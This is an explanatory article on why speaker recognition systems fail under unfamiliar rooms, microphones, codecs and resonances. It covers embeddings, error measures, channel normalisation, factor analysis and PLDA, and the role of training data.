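# How room, microphone and resonance effects outside the training data make speaker recognition fail

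## How a machine recognises a speaker and how its errors are counted

Speaker recognition means working out who is talking from a recording of their voice, whereas speech recognition turns speech into text regardless of who is talking. Banks use speaker recognition to check callers' identities (Barclays Wealth began doing so in 2013), and investigators use it to compare recordings. Current systems are neural networks trained on large collections of recorded speech to tell voices apart.

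A speaker recognition system receives a recording that carries traces of the acoustic channel as well as the voice. The channel consists of any objects in front of the face, the room, the microphone and the codec that compresses the sound for transmission. Training recordings cover only some of the channels that exist, and with other channels the network may treat a trace of the channel as a trait of the speaker.

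### From a recording to a score

A recent system that Yakovlev and Okhotnikov (2026) describe in *ReDimNet2* first cuts speech into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. Three seconds of speech, sampled 16,000 times a second, contain 48,000 samples and make just under 300 frames. Speech changes little within so short a frame, so a Fourier transform of each one gives a usable measure of how much energy lies at each frequency. Before the transform, a window function fades the frame out at both ends. The overlap makes up for this because sound that falls on the faded edge of one frame counts fully in a neighbouring one, as McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*. The magnitudes of these spectra, stacked in order of time, form a spectrogram.

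The next step reduces the detail in frequency, and does so unevenly. The mel scale approximates human hearing by stretching low frequencies and squeezing high ones:

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700), with f in hertz.

The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while the step from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz covers only about 15. Each of 80 triangular filters spaced along the mel scale adds up the energy in its own band, and the system takes the logarithm of each sum. It then subtracts each band's average over the recording from that band's values. This gives an array of 80 bands by nearly 300 frames. Some older systems also apply a cosine transform to each frame and use the resulting mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

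The array's length depends on how long the person spoke, and the network has to turn it into a list of numbers of fixed length. Its first layers process each frame together with some neighbouring frames. A pooling layer then computes the mean and standard deviation of their outputs over the whole recording. Newer designs use learned weights that make some frames count more than others. A last layer compresses these statistics into the speaker embedding. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) uses 192 numbers for it, and *Kiwano* (Rouvier and Bousquet, 2026), an open-source toolkit, uses 256. The direction of the embedding, as a vector, represents the speaker's voice, and no single number in it stands for pitch or accent.

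Training gives that direction its meaning. The network learns to identify which of several thousand speakers is talking in each training recording, under a loss function that stays high until the correct speaker's score exceeds every other speaker's by a fixed margin. The developers then discard the output layer, which scores the training speakers, and keep the layers that produce the embedding. They hope that a network trained to separate thousands of speakers will also separate new ones, and it does so very well when the recordings resemble the training data.

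To compare a new recording with a stored one, the system computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine is 1 when both vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It has become the common choice for scoring, though a few systems instead use probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a separately trained statistical model.

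### Two tasks, two kinds of wrong answer

In speaker verification, the caller claims an identity, and the system compares the new embedding with the one stored when the claimed person enrolled. It accepts the claim if the cosine similarity reaches a threshold. Speaker identification involves no claim; the system picks one person from a set of enrolled speakers. If the set is closed, it must name someone. Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017), in *VoxCeleb*, treat closed-set identification as ordinary classification, where the network assigns a probability to each of 1,251 speakers and the system picks the most probable one.

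Verification and identification can give very different results, as an invented example with four-number embeddings shows. Anna, Ben and Carla have enrolled with the embeddings (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and the verification threshold is 0.60. Anna speaks into a familiar microphone, which produces the embedding (8, 1, 0, 4). This vector has length 9, so its cosine with her stored embedding is 8/9, or 0.89. Verification accepts her, and identification by highest cosine names her correctly.

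Now Anna speaks again over an unfamiliar channel, and the network outputs (4, 5, 2, 6), also of length 9. The cosines are 0.44 with Anna, 0.56 with Ben and 0.22 with Carla. If she claims to be Anna, verification rejects her. Closed-set identification returns "Ben" for the same embedding, although 0.56 would also be too low for verification to accept her as Ben. The largest number in the embedding, the 6, lies in a direction that belongs to none of the three speakers. This could serve as a warning that something is wrong, but a rule that only selects the highest score does not use it.

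This matters for reading experiments. A wrong name from a closed set shows that one score overtook another, and both may have been poor.

### Counting the errors

Researchers test speaker verification on long lists of trials, each a pair of recordings. The two recordings come from the same person in a target trial and from different people in a non-target trial. A false rejection, or miss, is a target trial that scores below the threshold, and a false acceptance is a non-target trial that scores at or above it. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

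Suppose that five target trials score 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.41, and five non-target trials 0.62, 0.47, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.12.

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections | Normalised detection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 7.6 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4.2 |
| 0.64 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.4 |
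| 0.70 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.6 |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. Here that threshold is 0.50, and the EER is 20%.

The last column holds a measure that takes account of how often impostors turn up and how much each mistake costs. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, a benchmark for verification under varied conditions, write the detection cost at a threshold θ as

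D(θ) = C_miss · P_tar · P_miss(θ) + C_fa · (1 − P_tar) · P_fa(θ),

where P_miss and P_fa are the rates of false rejection and false acceptance, C_miss and C_fa the costs of one such error, and P_tar the assumed share of target trials. They set both costs to 1 and P_tar to 0.05, and divide D by the smaller of C_miss · P_tar and C_fa · (1 − P_tar), which is the cost of the better of two useless systems, one that accepts everybody and one that rejects everybody. A value of 1 therefore means that the system does no better than turning all callers away. The minimum detection cost (minDCF) is the lowest value that any threshold reaches, in the example 0.4. It falls at 0.64 and not at 0.50 because, with nineteen impostors assumed for every genuine speaker, a false acceptance weighs far more in the total. Desplanques and colleagues, like Rouvier and Bousquet, assume a target share of 0.01, so their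 minDCF figures do not compare directly with those of OpenSVBench.

Both measures use a threshold chosen after the test, when the correct answers are known, but a bank has to set its threshold beforehand. Suppose a new telephone line lowers all ten scores above by 0.20. Their order stays the same, and so do the EER and the minDCF. At the old threshold of 0.50, however, the system now rejects three of the five genuine callers instead of one. A channel can therefore cause errors that neither measure reflects, and a low EER under new conditions is reassuring only if the operator can reset the threshold for those conditions.

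### The data and the models

Nearly all the systems in this field use data from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech cut from celebrity interviews on YouTube. Nagrani and colleagues built the first part, VoxCeleb1, without human annotators. One program tracked faces, another checked whether the lips moved in time with the sound, and a third confirmed whose face it was. VoxCeleb1 holds 153,516 utterances from 1,251 people. *VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018) added 1.13 million utterances from 6,112 people, of whom 5,994 make up the usual training set. The recordings range from red carpets and stadiums to quiet studios and hand-held cameras, with plenty of chatter and room sound, but all of them come from videos that were put online.

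Researchers usually test models trained on VoxCeleb2 on three lists of trials from VoxCeleb1. The original list, VoxCeleb1-O, covers only the forty speakers whose names begin with E. VoxCeleb1-E contains 581,480 random pairs from the whole collection, and VoxCeleb1-H contains only pairs whose speakers share a nationality and gender, which makes impostors harder to tell apart.

The x-vector, a 2018 design, established the sequence of frame layers, pooling and embedding. Its frame layers take in only 15 frames at a time, about a sixth of a second. Desplanques and colleagues tested a large, improved version of the x-vector and measured 1.26% EER on the original VoxCeleb1 list.

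ECAPA-TDNN builds on the x-vector. It rescales the features in each frame according to properties of the whole recording, combines the outputs of several layers instead of using only the last, and lets the pooling layer weight frames differently for each feature. The larger version, with 14.7 million parameters, had an equal error rate of 0.87% on the same list.

ReDimNet2 treats its input alternately as a two-dimensional picture of time and frequency and as a one-dimensional sequence. Its largest version has 12.3 million parameters and a reported EER of 0.29% on the cleaned VoxCeleb1-O list. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov add that repeated training runs of this version averaged 0.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, so small differences between systems at this level mean little.

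Large pretrained speech encoders first learn from unlabelled speech, for instance by predicting hidden stretches of it, and then from recordings with speaker labels. *WavLM* (2021) describes an encoder pretrained on 94,000 hours of speech. Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, start from an encoder with about 600 million parameters, pretrained on 4.5 million hours of speech in 143 languages. With VoxBlink2, a second large speaker collection, added to the training data, their system reached an error rate of 0.14% on VoxCeleb1-O, and 0.12% after score calibration.

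In 2017, Nagrani and colleagues' best network had an EER of 7.8% on the original list, so the error on this kind of material has since fallen by a factor of about sixty. This progress only partly carries over to other conditions. Shangguan and colleagues tested 18 public systems, and the best averaged 9.96% over eleven groups of recording and speaking conditions.

### Source and filter

The standard explanation of what a spectrogram contains that belongs to the speaker is the source-filter theory, which Gunnar Fant developed for human speech. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, and their buzz is the source. The throat, mouth and nose, together called the vocal tract, act as a filter that strengthens some frequencies of the buzz and weakens others. *Hearing the physical condition* compares this to a violin, whose string sets the tune while its body shapes the tone.

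In terms of spectra, the filter multiplies the source. Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022), in *Tubes Among Us*, set it out this way: if G(f) is the spectrum of the source and V(f) the effect of the vocal tract at frequency f, the speech that leaves the lips has the spectrum

S(f) = V(f) · G(f).

Vocal folds that open and close 120 times a second produce energy at 120 Hz and its multiples, and listeners hear that rate as pitch. The vocal tract adds broad peaks to the spectrum, called formants. The simplest model treats the tract as a uniform tube about 17 centimetres long, closed at the folds and open at the lips, which puts the first three formants near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. Speakers shift the formants with their tongue and lips to form different vowels, but the size and shape of the tract limit the range of those shifts, so a person's anatomy affects the sound of everything they say.

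Anything beyond the lips that acts as a linear filter adds one more factor:

R(f) = C(f) · V(f) · G(f).

Here R(f) is the spectrum of the recording and C(f) the effect of an object, a room or a microphone. (Background noise adds to the sound instead of multiplying it, and most codecs do not behave like a fixed filter.) The recording contains only the product. A peak in R(f) at 700 Hz may come from the vocal tract or from a hollow object in front of the mouth, and its height alone is not enough to tell which. A network can separate the two only through regularities in its training data, such as the fact that formants move from vowel to vowel while a fixed object's resonances stay at the same frequencies.

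Source-filter theory assumes that the filter does not influence the source, a known weakness when a tube lengthens the vocal tract. *Subglottal pressure oscillations in anechoic and resonant conditions* cites a 1932 report by D. Weiss that singers' voices became unstable when he lengthened their vocal tract with a resonance tube. Pressure waves from the tube can change how the vocal folds vibrate. Treating the voice as the product of source and filter is a good approximation for ordinary speech, but a live person with a tube at the lips may produce a sound that no filter applied to an old recording of them would reproduce exactly.

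### Unfamiliar channels, evasion and impersonation

Nagrani and colleagues divide the factors that vary between recordings into intrinsic ones, which lie in the speaker (age, accent, emotion), and extrinsic ones, which include reverberation, channel and microphone effects. A recording is out-of-distribution with respect to its acoustic channel if the channel changes the sound in a way that the model's training data does not cover. That data includes any altered copies of recordings that developers add. The voice, language and words may all be ordinary. The term is relative to a particular model, because a channel that one model's training data does not cover may make up half of another's. A recording can also be out-of-distribution to a greater or lesser degree.

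Benchmarks use the related term "out-of-domain" more loosely. Rouvier and Bousquet apply it to whole datasets, such as Chinese speech or meetings recorded with distant microphones, which differ from VoxCeleb in several ways at once. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov's out-of-domain sets include a hard selection of pairs from VoxCeleb1 itself. A high error rate on an out-of-domain set is therefore not by itself evidence that the channel caused the errors.

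An unfamiliar channel can cause two kinds of error. In evasion, the system fails to recognise a person as themselves; in impersonation, it recognises them as a particular other person. Either can happen by accident. In verification, evasion is a false rejection, which only requires the score to drop below the threshold. Impersonation is a false acceptance, which requires the embedding to move close enough to one specific stored voice.

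Evasion and impersonation are more closely linked in a closed set. A speaker who evades recognition there always receives somebody else's name, as Anna received Ben's, and this counts as impersonation if Ben was the target. Ahmed and colleagues used closed-set identification when they had people speak through tubes chosen to make a system name a given target.

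## What rooms, microphones and codecs do to a voice, and what normalisation can undo

Imagine a single very short click at a speaker's lips. The microphone picks up the click and then weaker copies of it that have bounced off the desk, the walls and the ceiling. This pattern is the impulse response of the path from lips to recording. It describes the path completely as long as the path is linear and does not change. Speech is a rapid series of pressure values, each of which sets off its own scaled copy of the pattern, and the recording is the sum of all these copies plus noise:

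r(n) = Σₖ c(k) · s(n − k) + b(n).

Here n is the sample number, s(n) is the speech as it leaves the lips, c(k) is the strength of the copy that arrives k samples late, and b(n) is the background noise. The sum over k is a convolution. *A Review of Speaker Diarization* (Park, Kanda and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for working out who spoke when, uses the same model for several people talking at once. Each talker has a separate impulse response because each sits in a different place.

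A single echo can change the spectrum. Suppose the direct sound reaches the microphone with strength 1, and an echo with strength 0.5 arrives 5 milliseconds later because it travelled 1.7 metres further. At every multiple of 200 Hz, the echo arrives in step with the direct sound and the two add up to 1.5. Halfway between these frequencies they partly cancel, leaving 0.5. The difference is 9.5 decibels, and it affects anybody who speaks from that spot. The spectrum of the impulse response is the factor C(f) in the source-filter equation.

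Microphones have impulse responses too, usually much shorter than a room's. Linear filters in series combine into one, so c can represent an object at the lips, the room and the microphone together. The model assumes that nothing moves, because c changes when the speaker turns or walks. Bayram and Bulek (2017) warn in *Multichannel Linear Prediction for Blind Reverberant Audio Source Separation* that room responses can differ greatly from one position to another. The model also doesn't cover a microphone that clips the loudest peaks, since clipping is not linear.

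### What codecs add

Codecs act only partly as linear filters. A telephone line that takes 8,000 samples a second carries nothing above 4,000 Hz. This cutoff is a linear filter, but no later step can restore the lost frequencies. The line then encodes each sample in 8 bits, commonly by μ-law coding, which spaces its 256 levels finely near silence and coarsely at high amplitudes. By the μ-law formula, the levels around half of full amplitude are about 36 times as far apart as those around a hundredth of it. Rounding to the nearest level adds what McLoughlin and colleagues call quantisation noise, which grows and shrinks with the speech, unlike the hum of a fan.

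Mobile telephones mostly use codecs that behave even less like a fixed filter. In code-excited linear prediction, which Manfred Schroeder and Bishnu Atal developed in 1985, the encoder fits a filter to each short stretch of speech. It then searches a list of stored signals for the one that, once filtered, comes closest to the original, and transmits only the filter settings and the entry's number. The receiving telephone synthesises speech from these. The codec's effect therefore depends on what the person is saying at that moment, so no single impulse response can describe it.

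### Why a short filter turns into a constant

The system computes its spectra from windowed frames of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples. With w(n) for the window function and noise left aside, such a frame is

w(n) · r(n) = Σₖ c(k) · w(n) · s(n − k).

If the delay k is small compared with 400 samples, the window hardly changes over k samples, and w(n − k) can replace w(n). Each term of the sum is then the windowed speech, delayed by k samples and scaled by c(k). In a Fourier transform, a delay changes only the phase at each frequency, by an amount that is the same in every frame. The scaled and phase-shifted terms add up to C(f) times the spectrum of the speech in frame t:

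R(t, f) ≈ C(f) · S(t, f).

A logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log |R(t, f)|² ≈ log |S(t, f)|² + log |C(f)|².

The last term does not depend on t, so it shifts the log energy at frequency f by the same amount throughout the recording. The mean shifts by that amount too, so the term disappears when the system subtracts each band's mean. Engineers call this subtraction cepstral mean normalisation because older systems applied it to cepstral coefficients. Those coefficients are weighted sums of the log energies, so a constant shift in the log energies produces a constant shift in the coefficients.

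In one frequency band, three frames of speech might have levels of 60, 50 and 70 decibels. Their mean is 60, and subtracting it leaves 0, −10 and +10. A duller microphone that weakens this band by 12 decibels would record 48, 38 and 58. The mean is then 48, and subtracting it leaves the same values of 0, −10 and +10.

Sources differ on how short the filter has to be. Bayram and Bulek require the impulse response to fit inside the window, while Sadhu and Hermansky (2022), in *Blind Signal Dereverberation for Machine Speech Recognition*, want the window to be considerably longer than the response. They trace the principle to Thomas Stockham and colleagues, who used it in 1975 to remove the sound of primitive recording machines from old gramophone records.

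Mel bands add a further approximation, because each band sums the energy over a range of frequencies before the logarithm. The channel therefore contributes a constant only if C(f) is fairly even across that range. If C(f) has a narrow peak inside the band, the gain depends on whether one of the voice's harmonics falls on the peak, which changes as the pitch moves.

The subtraction removes the speaker's average spectrum along with the channel's, because the system has only their sum. If two people's voices differ by a steady 5 decibels in one band, the subtraction removes that difference too.

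### Reverberation longer than a frame

Reverberation time is the time a sound takes to decay by 60 decibels after its source stops. The simulated rooms in Sadhu and Hermansky's experiments had reverberation times of 0.5 and 0.7 seconds, at least twenty times the length of a 25-millisecond frame. With a reverberation time of 0.5 seconds, the sound decays by only 3 decibels over the length of a frame, so half of the reverberant energy is still to come after that.

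In this case the product has to give way to a sum over earlier frames, which Bayram and Bulek write, in the present notation, as

R(t, f) ≈ Σₗ C̃(l, f) · S(t − l, f),

where l counts frames back from the present one and C̃(l, f) is the strength with which the speech of l frames ago still sounds. The exact expression, which *U-DREAM* (2025) gives, also sums over neighbouring frequencies. *Multichannel Speech Separation and Enhancement Using the Convolutive Transfer Function* (2017) drops those cross-terms for simplicity, and relates the number of past frames to the reverberation time. With a new frame every 10 milliseconds, half a second is 50 frames.

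The logarithm of a sum does not split into separate logarithms, so the room's effect is no longer a constant that can be subtracted. The sound the room adds to a frame depends on what the person said just before. Suppose a vowel is 20 decibels louder than the consonant after it, and its reverberation starts out as strong as the direct sound. If the reverberation decays at 120 decibels per second, it takes about 170 milliseconds to fall to the level of the consonant, which may well be over by then.

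Sadhu and Hermansky showed how much depends on the length of the window. They applied the subtraction to the spectrum of a whole utterance at once, phase included, and estimated the room's contribution from 180 hours of speech in that room and 180 hours of clean speech. They tested speech recognition, not speaker recognition. In one large simulated room the word error rate fell from 75.7% to 29.4%, close to the 26.2% for clean speech. With windows of 1.5 seconds it was 37.5%. The impulse response stayed exactly the same throughout, and with only 50 hours of reverberant speech the error rate in a large room was 42.9%. A bank whose customers phone from home has neither a constant impulse response nor that much speech from each room.

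A more practical method, weighted prediction error, predicts the late reverberation in each frame from frames a little further back and subtracts the prediction, leaving the early reflections in place. Park and colleagues report small but consistent gains across almost all tasks. In the large room just mentioned, it lowered the word error rate only from 75.7% to 70.2%.

### The resonances of an ordinary room

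How much reverberation degrades a recording depends on both the reverberation time and the ratio of direct to reverberant sound, which varies with the distance to the microphone. Direct sound drops by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while reverberant sound is about equally loud throughout the room. The two are equally loud at the critical distance, which is roughly 0.057 · √(V/T) metres for a source that radiates evenly in all directions, where V is the room's volume in cubic metres and T is the reverberation time in seconds.

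A room of 5 by 4 by 2.5 metres with a reverberation time of 0.5 seconds has a critical distance of 57 centimetres. With the microphone 25 centimetres from the lips, the direct sound is about 7 decibels stronger than the reverberation. At 2.5 metres it is about 13 decibels weaker. The same room may therefore hardly affect a recording from a handheld telephone but affect one from a smart speaker on a shelf a great deal.

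Rooms also have resonances, at frequencies for which reflected waves reinforce one another. The lowest in this room is at 34 Hz, where half a wavelength fits into its length. At low frequencies the resonances stand apart, and each strengthens its own narrow range. Their number per hertz grows with the square of the frequency, and above the Schroeder frequency they overlap so densely that only a statistical description makes sense. A common approximation for it is

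f_S ≈ 2000 · √(T/V),

which gives 2000 · √(0.5/50) = 200 Hz for this room. Each resonance is about 4.4 Hz wide here. Around 200 Hz, roughly three of them overlap at any one frequency, and around 1,000 Hz nearly seventy do. Most of the frequencies that matter for speech, the formants included, lie in the dense region. A peak in the room's response there comes from many resonances that happen to add up, and it moves when the microphone does. A mel band near 1,000 Hz is about 100 Hz wide and averages over a good many such peaks, so an ordinary room does more harm by smearing speech over time than by colouring its spectrum. A tube has only a few, widely spaced resonances, and the averaging does not hide them.

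### Noise and lost bands

Noise breaks the derivation in another way, because it adds to the energy and the logarithm comes afterwards. Suppose steady noise with a level of 45 decibels joins the three frames from the example. The energies of speech and noise add, which gives these levels:

| In the band | Levels in the three frames (dB) | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Voice alone | 60, 50, 70 | 0, −10, +10 |
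| Voice weakened by 12 dB | 48, 38, 58 | 0, −10, +10 |
| Weakened by 12 dB, with noise | 49.8, 45.8, 58.2 | −1.5, −5.5, +7.0 |
| Weakened by 30 dB, with noise | 45.1, 45.0, 46.2 | −0.3, −0.4, +0.7 |

In the third row, the noise has raised the quietest frame by almost 8 decibels and the loudest by 0.2. Some systems also divide by the standard deviation. *Security Issues In Speech Watermarking for Information Transmission* (2013) shows that this normalisation undoes a shift and a uniform scaling, but not the non-linear part of the distortion. Here it gives −0.3, −1.1 and +1.3, which is closer to the clean speech's 0, −1.2 and +1.2 but still has the wrong shape.

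In *Blind normalization of speech from different channels*, Levin observes that a fixed linear channel with steady noise changes the features by a fixed, invertible function. Subtracting a mean can undo this function only if it is a plain shift. Levin instead rescales the features according to those already received over the same channel, which removes the effect of any such function. In his experiments, this removed more of the channel's effect than mean subtraction alone, and about as much as mean subtraction combined with a separate noise estimate.

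Inverting the channel helps little when it has removed nearly everything from a band, as in the last row of the table. There, twenty decibels of variation in the voice have shrunk to just over one, and real noise fluctuates by more than that from frame to frame. Dividing by the standard deviation would only magnify the fluctuations. A band without noise is also a problem, because the logarithm of an energy close to zero is a large negative number that tiny disturbances can change a lot. Liu, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2021), in *Parameterized Channel Normalization for Far-field Deep Speaker Verification*, tested a replacement for the logarithm that avoids this by dividing each energy by a running average and taking a root. This may keep the values stable, but it cannot recover speech that the channel has removed.

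Liu and colleagues also tested how much of the mean to subtract. They trained a neural speaker verification system on iOS recordings of 1,991 people, with simulated rooms and noise added. Test speakers enrolled through a good microphone 25 centimetres away, and the system then verified them from microphone arrays in a smart-home setting. Full subtraction gave equal error rates of 8.16%, 11.01% and 12.84% at three positions, the last being the farthest. Subtracting half of the mean gave 4.35%, 6.66% and 9.23%. Full subtraction probably did worse because it removes too much information about the speaker, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

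Liu and colleagues then let training choose the fraction to subtract in each band. At the farthest position, the error rose to 16.09%, higher than with full subtraction. They take this as a sign that learned settings are sensitive to differences between training and test recordings.

### Learning how channels vary

Mean subtraction uses no knowledge of real channels. Starting in the 2000s, researchers built statistical models that learn how recordings of the same person differ and then discount those differences.

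These models started from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes speech frames as a mixture of many bell-shaped clusters. A system first fitted the clusters to speech from many people. For each new recording, it shifted the cluster centres towards the recording's frames, so the shift reflected both the voice and the telephone. It then stacked all the centres into one long vector, the supervector M. *Front-End Factor Analysis For Speaker Verification*, by Dehak, Kenny and colleagues, used 2,048 clusters and 60 features per frame, which gives M 122,880 numbers.

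Joint factor analysis, which Kenny, Boulianne and colleagues (2007) treat in *Joint factor analysis versus eigenchannels in speaker recognition*, splits the supervector into parts:

M = m + V·y + U·x + D·z.

The vector m is the average over all speakers and channels. The columns of V are directions in which speakers differ, and the columns of U are directions in which recordings of the same speaker differ. D covers the speaker differences that V does not. The vectors y, x and z are the weights on V, U and D for a given recording. To find V and U, developers need speaker-labelled recordings of the same people over several channels. The system can then estimate x for a new recording and subtract U·x, the estimated channel contribution.

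The split turned out to be imperfect. Dehak and colleagues found that x, which should contain only the channel, also carried information about the speaker, so removing it discarded part of the voice. They gave up the separation at this stage and described both kinds of variation together:

M = m + T·w.

Training finds T by treating every recording as if it came from a different person. The vector w, called the i-vector, has only 400 numbers and served the same purpose as today's neural embedding. Dehak and colleagues compensated for the channel's effects afterwards, in this much smaller space. Linear discriminant analysis picked out directions in which different speakers vary much more than recordings of the same speaker, and a further step scaled down directions in which one speaker's recordings vary widely. With cosine scoring, the system reached an equal error rate of 1.12% on men's English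 telephone calls from a 2008 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA) replaces the cosine with a comparison of two hypotheses. In Park and colleagues' notation, the embedding of speaker i in recording j is

φᵢⱼ = μ + F·hᵢ + G·wᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall mean, F·hᵢ is the same in all recordings of a speaker, G·wᵢⱼ changes with the recording and its channel, and εᵢⱼ is a remainder. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the two embeddings if they share one h to their probability if each has its own. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer, 2021) uses a common simpler form that merges the last two terms into one.

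PLDA gives little weight to embedding values that change with the channel, such as the telephone used, whether they favour one speaker or two. In an invented example with one-number embeddings, speakers vary around zero with a variance of 1, recordings of the same speaker vary around that speaker's value with a variance of 0.1, and both recordings in a trial have the value 1. If one speaker and two speakers were equally likely beforehand, this agreement makes one speaker 3.7 times as probable as two. If recordings of the same speaker instead vary with a variance of 4, the same agreement makes one speaker only 1.06 times as probable.

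The discount depends on how well the training data represents the changes between recordings. Suppose a new kind of channel moves the second recording from 1 to −1, in a direction where the training data had a variance of only 0.1. PLDA then favours two different speakers by about 3,700 to 1, though the speaker is the same. Likewise, joint factor analysis and the corrections applied to i-vectors can discount only the kinds of variation present in their training data.

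### Telephone data for telephones

*Impact of Prior Channel Information for Speaker Identification* (Vaquero, Scheffer and Karajekar, 2009) measured this limit directly. The study used one joint factor analysis system and changed only the recordings from which it learned U, the channel directions. The tests used telephone calls and interviews recorded with various microphones. For each source of channel data, the table gives the lowest equal error rate across the different numbers of directions tried, except in the last row, which is for a single set of 350 directions.

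| Recordings used to learn the channel directions | EER, interviews | EER, telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 11.7% |
| Telephone calls | 15.4% | 6.7% |
| Telephone conversations recorded with other microphones | 5.0% | 10.7% |
| Interviews with six people | 8.9% | 12.4% |
| All of these together | 4.3% | 6.0% |

Compensation learned from telephone data cut the error on telephone calls by over 40% and on interviews by less than a tenth. Microphone data did the reverse. Channel directions learned from the interview recordings, which came from only six people, made the error on telephone calls slightly higher than with no compensation, and helped interviews less than the microphone data did. Vaquero and colleagues suspect that the change of microphone matters more than the change from conversation to interview, but the microphone data also came from many more speakers (96).

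The bottom row is more encouraging because adding data for one kind of channel did not worsen the results for another. A system also doesn't need training data from every channel because, as Vaquero and colleagues point out, it can represent an unfamiliar channel as a combination of known ones. A new telephone poses little difficulty if its effect lies along directions already in U, but the system cannot subtract an object's effect on the voice if it lies in a direction missing from U.

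Ferrer and colleagues warn that when an unfamiliar channel shifts all the scores, decisions made with the old threshold can be worse than random. In their method, the conversion of scores into likelihood ratios depends on the length of the speech and on a few numbers, computed from the embeddings, that describe the recording conditions. After training on a range of datasets, the method gave better-calibrated scores on held-out datasets, including some markedly unlike the training data.

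Systems that score by cosine alone have no trained stage after the network that could correct for channel effects. Their tolerance of unfamiliar channels has to come from the network's training recordings, which developers supplement with copies altered with simulated rooms and noise.

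## How training data set the range of conditions a model tolerates

A speaker network learns to ignore a change of channel if its training data contains that change between recordings of the same person. The training loss is low when each recording scores highest for its own speaker. If Anna recorded some of her speech in a kitchen and some in a car, a network that responds strongly to the difference between the two places puts her recordings far apart. This raises the loss, so training weakens the response. If Anna recorded only in the kitchen and Ben only in the car, the same response helps separate them, so training strengthens it.

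In an invented example, a system describes each recording with two numbers, one for the voice and one for the room. Anna averages +1 on both and Ben averages −1 on both. The voice number has a variance of 1 between recordings, but the room number has a variance of 0.1 because neither person changes room. Linear discriminant analysis weights each number by the difference between the speakers' averages divided by the variance, so the room gets ten times the weight of the voice. A positive score means Anna, and a typical recording of her scores 1 + 10 = 11. When she moves to the car, where Ben recorded, her room number becomes −1. She then scores 1 − 10 = −9, and the system names Ben by a wide margin. If both had recorded equally often in both places, their average room numbers would be the same and the room's weight would be zero.

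Training data can leave some weights undetermined. Suppose a third number measures a resonance that no training recording contains, so it is always zero in training. Every weight on it gives the same loss, so the data does not determine the model's output when the number is 5. In a real network, every frequency band carries information about voices, so the network is likely to respond to an unfamiliar resonance as it does to a difference between voices.

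### Traces of the channel in real embeddings

VoxCeleb2 lies between these extremes. Its training speakers appear in 145,569 recordings, or about 24 each, so the network is trained on each person over several channels. But each recording belongs to only one person, so a network that could recognise every video by its acoustics would get every training label right.

Experiments confirm that embeddings contain traces of the channel. *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025) reports that three older kinds of embedding can be used to identify which of six handsets made a recording, with accuracy well above the 16.7% expected from guessing. Studies reviewed in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) found that x-vectors contain information about the channel and even about which augmentation the developers had applied. The x-vectors still worked well for verification, so traces of the channel need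 not cause errors as long as the channels are familiar.

*Delving into VoxCeleb* (Chung, Huh and Mun, 2019) tested whether it helps to reduce the trace that recording conditions leave in a network's output. The researchers trained networks on VoxCeleb1 without augmentation and tested them on 9,486 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair came from the same speaker, and in half of the pairs they also came from the same video. One network's output separated the same-video pairs from the others with an equal error rate of 20.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained a version alongside a second network, which learned to detect from the main network's output whether two clips shared a video. An extra loss term penalised the main network when this detection was possible. The error rate of same-video detection rose to 25.7%, so much of the trace remained.

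Relying less on the channel as a clue lowered the speaker verification model's equal error rate (EER) on the original test recordings from 5.71% to 5.26%. Chung and colleagues also played these recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with a conference microphone, a channel missing from the training data. The EER fell more on the re-recordings, from 13.14% to 10.56%, but was still twice as high as on the originals.

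Self-supervised training, which uses no speaker labels, gives more direct evidence. In a method called SimCLR, the network learns to produce similar embeddings for two segments of the same utterance and different embeddings for segments of different utterances. Both segments of an utterance come from the same channel, so the channel identifies a matching pair as well as the voice does. Lepage and Dehak (2025), in *SSPS*, trained a network this way on VoxCeleb2, adding noise and reverberation to the segments to make the channel less reliable as a clue, and got an equal error rate of 6.30% on VoxCeleb1-O. When they used speaker labels only to take the second segment from a different recording of the same person, the rate fell to 1.72%, close to the 1.34% of a network with ordinary supervised training.

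Mood, topic and age can also differ between two recordings of a person, so the channel may not explain the whole gain. Another self-supervised method, DINO, gained less from the same change (its error fell from 3.07% to 2.36%). Even so, real variation within speakers clearly contributed something that added noise and simulated rooms had not. *Self-Supervised Frameworks for Speaker Verification via Bootstrapped Positive Sampling* (2025), a longer treatment of the same work, also concludes that these alterations do not reproduce the diversity of a person's real recordings. Lepage and Dehak got most of the benefit without labels by grouping the embeddings into clusters during training and taking the second segment from a neighbouring cluster, which often held another recording of the same person. This lowered SimCLR's error to 2.57%.

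### How augmentation works

Augmentation artificially adds variation within speakers. A program alters a training recording as another channel might and keeps the speaker's label, so the training data contains the same voice over two channels.

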